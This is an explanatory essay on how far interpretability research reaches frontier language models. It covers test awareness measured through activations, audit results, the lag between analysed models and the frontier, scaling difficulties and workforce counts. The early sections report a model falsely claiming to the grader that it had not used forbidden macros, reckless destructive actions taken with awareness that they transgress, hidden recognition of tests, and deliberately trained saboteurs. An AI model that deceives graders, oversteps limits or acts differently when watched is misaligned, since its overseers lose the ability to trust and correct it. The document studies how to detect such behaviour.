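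Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure unspoken awareness of tests. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. The share of aware responses was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It was below 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share.

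These percentages are more trustworthy for comparisons than as absolute levels. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised them, and in the blackmail test the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed openly. But the measure rose when researchers strengthened the test-related directions and fell when they suppressed them. It also stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the test questions to look like real requests. Some of the awareness on SWE-bench may be harmless, since a model can recognise a famous benchmark without behaving differently.

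The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. During training, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The model wrote nothing about its reasons, but the NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. An attentive reader could have caught the false statement from the program itself, though only the NLA gave evidence of the motive.

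Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Both models are at or near the frontier, so interpretability tools can produce findings about current systems.

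### When written reasoning reveals less

Auditors have relied heavily on models' written reasoning because it takes little effort to read, but it is becoming less useful. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser, more jargon-filled and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and says the model does not always write down when it is aware of being tested or graded.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, raises the same concern about another model. It points out that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever a model doesn't write down, and argues that Anthropic underestimates how often Opus 4.8 recognises a test. It also notes that many of the AI systems that judged Opus 4.8 belong to the same model family and may share its assumptions. Even awareness expressed in writing is hard to measure. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The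 System Card*, Anthropic found more of it in Opus 4.8 than in recent models, but data from Petri, its automated auditing agent, suggested the opposite.

The adequacy gap can therefore widen even as interpretability tools improve. If a model writes down half of its important reasoning instead of nine-tenths, tools that read activations have to recover five times as much to give auditors the same information.

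Methods that put activations into words might also miss a large part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can describe, control and reason with, and that a much larger volume of automatic processing goes on beneath them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already suggested that an NLA might miss information that a model cannot express in language, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, though they had seen no sign of this in their own audits. If a dangerous habit were part of the automatic processing, a probe or a circuit study might find it more easily than an NLA.

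### The problems that audits miss

Bricken and colleagues asked about Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, "Did our audit catch everything?" No published audit of a released model seems to have measured what share of problems it missed.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a real audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, and gave these and two harmless versions to an auditor who did not know which was which. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The auditor read a selection and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own reports and scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid the evidence from individual conversations.

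The test used a lighter version of Anthropic's normal audit and relied on the models' behaviour instead of their activations, so it doesn't show how much interpretability adds. No one had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Three successes are also too few to establish a low miss rate. An audit that missed 60% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time (0.4³). To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, auditors would need to catch 29 in a row. Taylor and colleagues likewise say they cannot estimate a detection rate from their ten models, five of which were in a practice game.

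AuditBench is large enough to estimate how often auditing tools miss a planted behaviour, and its best tool missed it 42% of the time, even with ten guesses. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, so it does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Its rates also may not apply to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and unusually readable part of its activations, which could make planted flaws easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

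## How far the largest analysed model lags behind the frontier

Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. In the same year, researchers were still publishing work on a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The lag depends heavily on the depth of analysis, so each depth needs a separate calculation.

Tracing and testing circuits by hand takes the most work. Building dictionaries of features, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), takes less, and describing neurons or activations automatically takes the least human labour per item.

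The simplest measure of the lag is the model's age when researchers published their analysis. The table lists the largest or most capable models for each depth. A dash in the last column means no usable compute estimate exists for at least one of the two models.

| Depth | Model analysed | Model's date | Analysis | Age | Frontier at the time | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | InceptionV1 | 2014 | Mar 2020 | About 6 years | GPT-3 (two months later) | – |
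| Circuit | GPT-2 small | Feb 2019 | Nov 2022 | 45 months | GPT-3.5 | – |
| Circuit | Chinchilla 70B | Mar 2022 | Jul 2023 | 16 months | GPT-4 | 36 |
| Circuit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | Mar 2025 | 5 months | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – |
| Circuit (one small case) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Before release | 0 | Itself | – |
| Dictionary | One-layer research model | – | Oct 2023 | – | GPT-4 | – |
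| Dictionary | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 2 months | GPT-4o | – |
| Dictionary | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Jun 2024 | 15 months | GPT-4o | – |
| Dictionary | DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | Spring 2025 | About 3 months | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Dictionary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Before release | 0 | GPT-5 | – |
| Dictionary (every layer) | Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | 9 months | GPT-5.2 | – |
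| Dictionary | Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Undated | – | GPT-5 | 16 |
| Description | GPT-2 XL | Nov 2019 | May 2023 | 42 months | GPT-4 | – |
| Description | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Before release | 0 | Itself | – |
| Description | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 | 80 days | GPT-6 Astra | – |

### Circuits

In July 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of how Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla was 16 months old. It had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to

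6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 36 times as much as Chinchilla. Training compute grew 4.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and at that rate a 36-fold increase takes about two and a half years. The lag is longer when measured by compute than by age because Chinchilla's training compute was already below the trend when the model appeared.

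The table also shows the lag at its lowest, because it gives each model's age on the day the study came out, and the record model keeps getting older until the next study. GPT-2 small was 53 months old just before the Chinchilla study replaced it, and Chinchilla was three years old when Anthropic published its study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By November 2026, Haiku was 25 months old. No later study seems to have traced and tested circuits for a comparable range of behaviours in a stronger model, so by this standard the lag has grown by 20 months since March 2025.

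Haiku was also a small model for its date. It scores 127.6 in the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4, from March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition. The frontier therefore passed Haiku's level between those two dates, 9 to 24 months before the circuit study. Haiku was five months old at the time of the study, so its lag in capability was at least four months longer than its age.

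Studies of the same rhyming couplet about a rabbit allow a direct comparison of an old and a new model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported a planned rhyme found in a circuit study of Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later studied the couplet in Opus 4.6, the frontier model, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which gives a shallower analysis because it does not trace the steps between activations.

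The same researchers did make an attribution graph for Opus 4.6, for a case where a code tool returned 492 instead of 491. If one graph is enough, the lag for circuits is zero. I count this as only a partial case, because they used the graph to check a hypothesis about a single answer. In the Haiku study, researchers suppressed features on the path from Dallas to Austin and watched the answer change.

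### Dictionaries of features

The lag for dictionaries fell quickly. In October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analysed a one-layer model. By May 2024 Anthropic had a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which EIN Presswire's *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* calls the company's second-most powerful system. In September 2025 Anthropic used SAE features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

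Sonnet 4.5 has an age of zero but still lags somewhat in capability. It scores 147.2 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.3 in April 2025, five months earlier. The five-month lag is approximate because the scores are uncertain by several points. The case for zero lag is stronger for Opus 4.6, which scores 155.3, about a point above GPT-5.2 Pro, the best earlier model. GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scores only slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

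Outside the large laboratories, the biggest SAEs have come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and described them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* later described an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

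Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much the lag depends on the measure. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the model it builds on, gives a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The model uses only 32 billion of those parameters on each token, so its pretraining took about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training the finished Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, both of which it labels speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (16 times as much) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about 120 times as much). If training compute grows 4.3 times a year, the gap to GPT-5 is about two years of growth and the gap to Grok 4 is more than three.

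Kimi K2 Thinking was much closer to the frontier in capability than in compute. It scores 145.6, less than two points below Grok 4, and o3 had passed that level only seven months before Kimi K2 Thinking's release. Because the two models score almost the same despite a 120-fold difference in compute, I would measure the lag by capability and treat the compute ratio as a rough guide. Compute works better for comparing models with similar designs, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

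A dictionary for a large model may also cover only a small part of it. Goodfire's SAE covers one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but the largest of these has 27 billion parameters and was nine months old when Gemma Scope 2 was released. Anyone who counts only models with public dictionaries for every layer would have to measure the lag from Gemma 3.

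### Automatic descriptions

OpenAI published its automatic descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons in May 2023, 42 months after releasing the full model. Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and later on Claude Mythos Preview. The lag fell from 42 months to zero in less than three years.

However, the two methods describe different things: OpenAI covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, while an NLA describes the whole activation at one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The one for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than the other two throughout training, but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The three NLAs received different amounts of training, so this does not show that a stronger model is harder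 to describe. Still, a method that can be applied to the newest model may not describe it as well as it describes older ones.

Kimi K3 is the most important case from outside the laboratories that train frontier models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis gives its release date as 27 July 2026. Cammarata's essay appeared on 15 October, 80 days after the release.

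The lag was longer when measured by capability. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, K3 scored just below GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 dates from June, so K3 was at least four months behind by mid-October, when GPT-6 Astra was also available.

The evidence for the K3 analysis is thin because the passage thezvi quotes from the essay leaves the details to a companion paper. Hindustan Times said it was too early to tell whether the approach would scale to frontier models.

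Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for customers, separately tried a simpler tool on K3. The tool, Anthropic's J-lens, takes the model's internal state at one token and ranks the words which that state makes the model more likely to output. Fireworks fitted the lens on 14 passages, tested it on 10 other prompts, and reported the same kinds of signals in K3 as in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is a vendor's account of a small test, but it shows that someone outside Moonshot AI could read K3's internal states.

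### Whether only the deep methods still lag

Roughly speaking, the lag has disappeared since 2025 for shallow methods used inside laboratories but persists for deep ones. Anthropic can read features and descriptions from a new model before release, but the broadest set of tested circuits still comes from Haiku.

This pattern does not fit 2023, when the order was reversed. The largest model with automatic descriptions, GPT-2 XL, was then 42 months old, while the largest with a circuit study was 16 months old. OpenAI could have described the neurons of a newer model, but GPT-2 XL was small, public and convenient for developing a method. The GPT-4 SAE is another exception. OpenAI had full access to the model, but the SAE came 15 months after the model's release, while Anthropic's SAE came two months after the release of its model.

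Researchers also choose old models for good reasons. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to a ten-year-old model. Researchers had already mapped its curve detectors neuron by neuron, so the new features could be compared with a well-studied set. The lag was longer than in 2020, but it came from the researcher's choice, not from a limit of the method.

Research on newer models also lags behind the frontier. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes a recent experiment in which researchers watched the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it counted to five and tried to "introspect deeply". Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and has released several stronger models since.

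Slow methods also fall behind because developers now replace their best models every few months. According to Epoch AI's release dates, Claude Opus 4.5 came out 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later, and Opus 4.7 came 70 days after that. If a six-month circuit study had begun on the day Sonnet 4.5 came out, two newer models would have been released before it finished. To keep the lag at zero, researchers would need a method that gives useful results within about ten weeks, or findings that carry over from one model to the next.

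All the cases of zero lag in the table come from one company. Other developers may do similar work without publishing it, so the table can't show how common it is to inspect a model's activations before release.

### What outside researchers can reach

Researchers outside an AI laboratory can usually query a closed model but cannot see its activations, so for interpretability they need open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models they analyse therefore lag behind the frontier by at least the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones.

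In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag between open-weight models and the frontier at three months. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier.

The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

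The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on private tests. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them may use outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores below its real ability.

Outside researchers also need time to analyse the model. If an open model starts four months behind the closed frontier and takes another 80 days to analyse, as K3 did, the result comes out about six and a half months behind. If the model starts eight months behind, the result comes out about ten and a half months behind.

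Downloading a model's weights is often not enough to study it. Goodfire noted that most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run, so it also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which people can study on an ordinary computer without loading the model.

Kimi K2 Thinking needed even more equipment. Goodfire says a useful SAE for a small model may need tens of millions of tokens, but for this model it collected activations on 3 billion. The activations from a single layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression. One copy of the model ran on eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens a second, so 3 billion tokens would take about 60 hours, or six hours with ten copies on 80 GPUs. Few students could afford that much computing, though a company can.

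Most outside researchers therefore use tools and dictionaries that others have trained. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, offers Gemma Scope 2, Anthropic's J-lens and NLAs, and circuit-tracing tools from Fudan University. It also has a May 2026 dictionary for Qwen3-32B but does not run that model, so visitors cannot test the features on their own text there.

These services can disappear. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* offered access to an SAE for what the company then believed was the most capable open model with interpretability tools. Goodfire deprecated the demo and API in February 2026, so anyone who had built on them had to find a replacement, even though the model was still available.

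Limited access to models also restricts who can check a laboratory's findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so others can test the method, but they cannot repeat the analysis of Opus 4.6 without its activations. Inventing the method did not require such access, since Chalnev independently developed a closely related one at about the same time. The Anthropic paper lists its own work at frontier scale as one of the differences between the two.

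### The models that most papers use

The largest analysed model can be close to the frontier even when most interpretability research is done on models far behind it. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of the model sizes used in interpretability papers, so it is unclear whether the typical lag has shrunk.

The studies in earlier sections give only a rough idea of the gap, since they are not a random sample. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters. The 2026 study of how curved surfaces affect SAEs used models with 2 and 9 billion, and AuditBench used one with 70 billion. All of these models are at least 40 times smaller than Kimi K3 by total parameters.

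Someone could easily measure the lag properly by taking every interpretability paper from a few large conferences, recording the most capable model in each, and looking up when the frontier first reached that model's score. The median gap between that date and the paper's date would show how far behind the usual study is, and the smallest gap would show how close the best-equipped teams can get. If the smallest gap fell to zero while the median stayed at two or three years, the newest findings about frontier models would rest on the work of a few teams, and most other researchers would be unable to repeat it.

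## Whether interpretation gets harder as models grow

Most interpretability findings come from models far smaller than frontier models, so it matters whether the same work gets harder as models grow. A larger model could have more parts to explain, each part could take more effort to explain, or the parts together could be too much for anyone to understand. These possibilities need to be considered separately, because AI tools might make it very easy to explain one feature without giving anyone an overview of a billion features.

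### How sparse features outnumber dimensions

The number of parts depends on how many features a network can store. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this by training tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, b is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Suppose h has only two numbers and there are four features to store. The network can put two features on each axis, pointing in opposite directions:

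h = (x₁ − x₂, x₃ − x₄)

If x₁ is 1 and the others are 0, then h = (1, 0). The network reads x₁ from the positive side of the first axis and x₂ from the negative side, so it recovers both values. All four features fit into two dimensions without error, as long as two features on the same axis are never active together. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, they cancel and the network loses both.

Sharing an axis therefore reduces error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose two equally important features are each active with probability p, independently of each other, and an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. If they share an axis, the expected squared error is p²/3. If the network gives the axis to one feature and always outputs the average value of the other, the error is p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without, about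 nine times as much. When both features are always active, sharing gives four times the error of not sharing.

Given five features and two dimensions, the trained networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was inactive 90% of the time, they stored all five, as the pentagon of arrows described in the first section.

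If real networks do the same, counting their neurons underestimates how much there is to explain. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network may be noisily simulating a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, and researchers would have to explain that larger network. Its size might still grow at a manageable rate. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but in experiments where all features were equally common and important, doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features learned. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far any of this applies to real networks.

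How hard a model is to interpret also depends on factors other than size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used toy models in which some features were more common than others. The models represented common features better, and most features were either almost fully represented or missing. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, changed the degree of superposition, so two networks of the same size could differ in how hard they are to interpret.

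### Rare concepts and "dark matter"

A larger model presumably knows more rare concepts, and these are the most expensive ones to find. If concept frequencies follow the power law described earlier, i^−(1+a) for the concept ranked i, the share of concept occurrences that a dictionary of n latents misses falls roughly as n^−a. Reducing this share tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as many latents. With a = 0.5, that means a hundred times as many:

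| Share of occurrences missed | Latents needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59 |
| 1% | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 590,000 |

Each tenfold reduction would take ten times as many latents if a = 1, but more than a million times as many if a = 0.163, the exponent from the measured errors of GPT-4's dictionaries. Missing concepts may not be the only cause of those errors, so the million-fold figure is only a rough guide.

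Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, gives an example in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One of Anthropic's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about its street corners. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

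Taken literally, that would mean 1.3 billion features, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. The 13 million most common would be 1% of the features but about 79% of all occurrences. The coverage gap would therefore be 99% if one counts every feature equally, or about 21% if one weights features by how often the model uses them.

Olah compares the missing features to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its effects. He thinks the vast majority of features may be missing, and that finding features rarer than some level may be impossible without a breakthrough. Engels and colleagues instead use the term for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce.

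Olah adds that rare features matter less because they seldom appear. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of a model's output, but less reassuring for safety. A password that unlocks a hidden ability is also very rare in ordinary text, so the adequacy gap could depend on features that hardly affect the coverage gap.

DailyAI quotes Anthropic as saying that the set of features it had found was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model did. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the scaling of GPT-4's dictionaries makes it plausible. At the rate measured there, a dictionary for one layer would need about 2,000 times as much compute to have 100 times as many latents.

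A model may not even have a definite number of features. Olah discusses features with several dimensions, such as the days of the week. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, one could count a single feature for the whole week, seven features for the days, or infinitely many for all the points between them. The amount to explain, N in the first section's calculation, depends on this choice.

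### Olah's curve

More parts would be less of a problem if each part became easier to understand, which Chris Olah has suggested might happen. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes a curve he drew of interpretability against model strength.

The curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, have coefficients that are easy to read. It then dips because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as models approach human ability and their concepts become clearer. Beyond that point it falls because the concepts, though still clear, become increasingly alien to people.

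The evidence for the dip and the rise comes from image models, and Olah described it in a comment on a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* Among models that recognise handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah stressed that these observations were not systematic and that he had made the graph around 2017 to express a vague intuition.

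He also listed other possible explanations. The weaker models may have memorised quirks of small datasets, the stronger ones may use less superposition, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. Neel Nanda raised the last possibility in the exchange that prompted the post. Tiny image models are hard to interpret, but single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, so language models show no sign of the early dip. Olah replied that superposition is probably the main difficulty in language models, because their features tend to be sparser than those of image models.

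Clear concepts could also be hard to find. In a review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that people easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. He also doubted that the concepts in image models were as human as they looked, because the images that most strongly activate a neuron can be bizarre when a program searches widely enough.

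The curve's final fall may matter more for current frontier models. Olah guessed that AlphaGo has abstractions that people could learn, but only with increasing effort as they become more alien. Frontier models now solve mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, so they may have passed the curve's peak in some fields and still be near it in others. In that case, a single curve would be too simple to describe a whole model.

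One reader suggested plotting the total capability that people can explain instead of how easy a model is to explain. People might fully understand a tiny transformer that does almost nothing. They might explain a smaller share of a larger model's capability but still explain more in total.

### A test with people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the best direct test of whether single units become easier to interpret as models grow. It used human subjects to compare nine image models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, so the comparison starts at the model size where Olah's observations stopped.

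The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant had to say which of two other images activated the unit more. Someone who understood what the unit detects would usually be right, and someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

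People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Neither more parameters nor more training images made a practically relevant difference, although some models had trained on 400 million images and others on about one million. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. When the researchers replaced the real example images with synthetic ones, computed to activate the unit as strongly as possible, people did worse on every model.

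The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the ones that activated a unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons had the same weakness.

The result counts against the predicted rise, at least after InceptionV1, and equally against the idea that larger models have units that are harder to interpret. But the study covered a limited range of sizes. The largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas frontier language models have grown far more than that since 2020. Zimmermann and colleagues could not test an existing vision model with 22 billion parameters because its weights were not public. The models differed in design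 as well as size, and the study tested single units, not directions that combine several.

For language models, the evidence on scale is less direct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained probes for over 100 features on seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, which would make it easier to locate. But different features followed different patterns as models grew, and probes do not test whether a person would understand the selected neurons. The results are consistent with Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower in larger models, but they do not confirm that the neurons become easier to explain.

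### When models write the explanations

Paying people to check every unit in a large model is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, about $3.60 per unit, testing the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B would cost almost $6 million, and testing Olah's 1.3 billion features would cost over $4 billion. The tests would only measure whether people could predict each unit's activity from examples, and someone would still have to write the explanations.

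Language models can do much of this work instead. In one experiment in Anthropic's 2024 updates, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts, to see whether the matching features activated when they should. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks. But even 20 million tokens of text contained too few relevant passages to test the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so features for rare concepts remain hard to test even when a model does the rating.

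Cost per part could also fall if, as Cammarata argues, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean. If every doubling of the number of explained parts made the next ones 20% cheaper, a model with ten times as many parts would cost about 4.8 times as much to explain. The 20% is invented, and the saving would have to be much larger to keep the total cost constant, because the average cost per part would have to fall to a tenth. Larger models also add rarer parts, which would raise the cost.

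### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Explaining the parts of a network one at a time doesn't explain how they work together, and searching for the right combination can take a great deal of computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten neurons from a network of 100. Doubling the network to 200 neurons makes an exhaustive search about 1,300 times longer.

Cleverer methods might avoid trying every combination, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that for many versions of the problem, no method can be fast in every case. In one version, a program is given a network, an input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network, or report that none exists. This problem is NP-hard, so unless the widely believed conjecture that P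 ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

The problem stays hard for shallow networks, and accepting approximate answers does not make it easier under any of the five definitions of approximation the researchers considered. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder than finding one that matches it on a single input. This may be why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and then fail on other inputs.

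These proofs concern the worst case. They apply to multilayer perceptrons, treating individual neurons as the units, and some assume all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. Transformers contain such perceptrons, so the results carry over to searches for circuits of neurons inside them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

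They also found easier problems that remain useful. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may include others that do nothing. A program can find one quickly by removing neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change is quasi-minimal, because the last neuron removed is essential to it.

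Practical methods do not guarantee the smallest circuit, and the computation they need grows much more slowly. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs computation that grows with L(L − 1)d², where L is the number of locations it examines in the network and d is their width. Doubling both the layers and the width of a transformer gives it about eight times as many parameters, and analyzing it then takes about 16 times as much computation. That increase is manageable, so the hardness results do not rule out circuit research on large models, but they do give researchers reason to expect circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on some inputs.

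### Whether anyone can grasp the whole

Even a complete and correct list of parts and circuits might be too long to understand. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah imagined turning a neural network back into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Gabriel Goh, Olah's colleague at OpenAI, wrote in the comments that such code should be able to replace the original network without reducing its accuracy. The SAE trained on GPT-4 fell far short of that standard at a single layer.

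The kernel has tens of millions of lines, but no programmer needs to remember them all because programmers deliberately divide it into sections and work on one at a time. Something similar could work for a neural network if the meaning of each feature did not depend on the values of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this property decomposability and consider it essential, because it would let people reason about a model without keeping all of it in mind. They hypothesise that it is widespread in networks, but nothing in ordinary training requires a network to have convenient boundaries between its parts.

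In 2024 Olah still said that one of the field's main unsolved problems was how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Anthropic said in 2025 that people might need AI help to make sense of circuits for long chains of reasoning. evhub likewise thought that Olah's curve might keep rising, or at least level off, if the human reader had AI help.

In that case, the limit would be how far people can trust a summary of something they have not read, rather than how much one person can read. They could test the summary's predictions, as researchers did when they changed Texas to California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model answered "Sacramento". A summary of a whole model would imply far more predictions than anyone could check, so people would have to choose the most important ones to test.

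## Researchers, money and computing on each side

Larger models contain more to explain, so interpretability needs growing resources just to keep pace. Its workforce and funding have grown quickly since 2024, but from a very small base, and the companies that build frontier models spend at least a hundred times as much. These inputs indicate how much effort is available to close the coverage gap, the lag and the adequacy gap, but they don't measure any of the three.

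### How many people work on interpretability

No one seems to have counted interpretability researchers in 2020. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Its own team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired 10 people in 2023.

In 2025, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If his estimate and Anthropic's earlier one describe the same group, it grew at most threefold in less than two years. They may not, because Anthropic counted only mechanistic interpretability. Both companies also had something to gain, since Anthropic was advertising jobs and Ho was arguing for more investment in a neglected field.

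A list of AI safety organisations from September 2025 gives a similar total by a different method. Its compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. The ten organisations listed under interpretability had an estimated 122 full-time staff, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce, a research lab. All ten started in 2021 or later, six of them in 2024.

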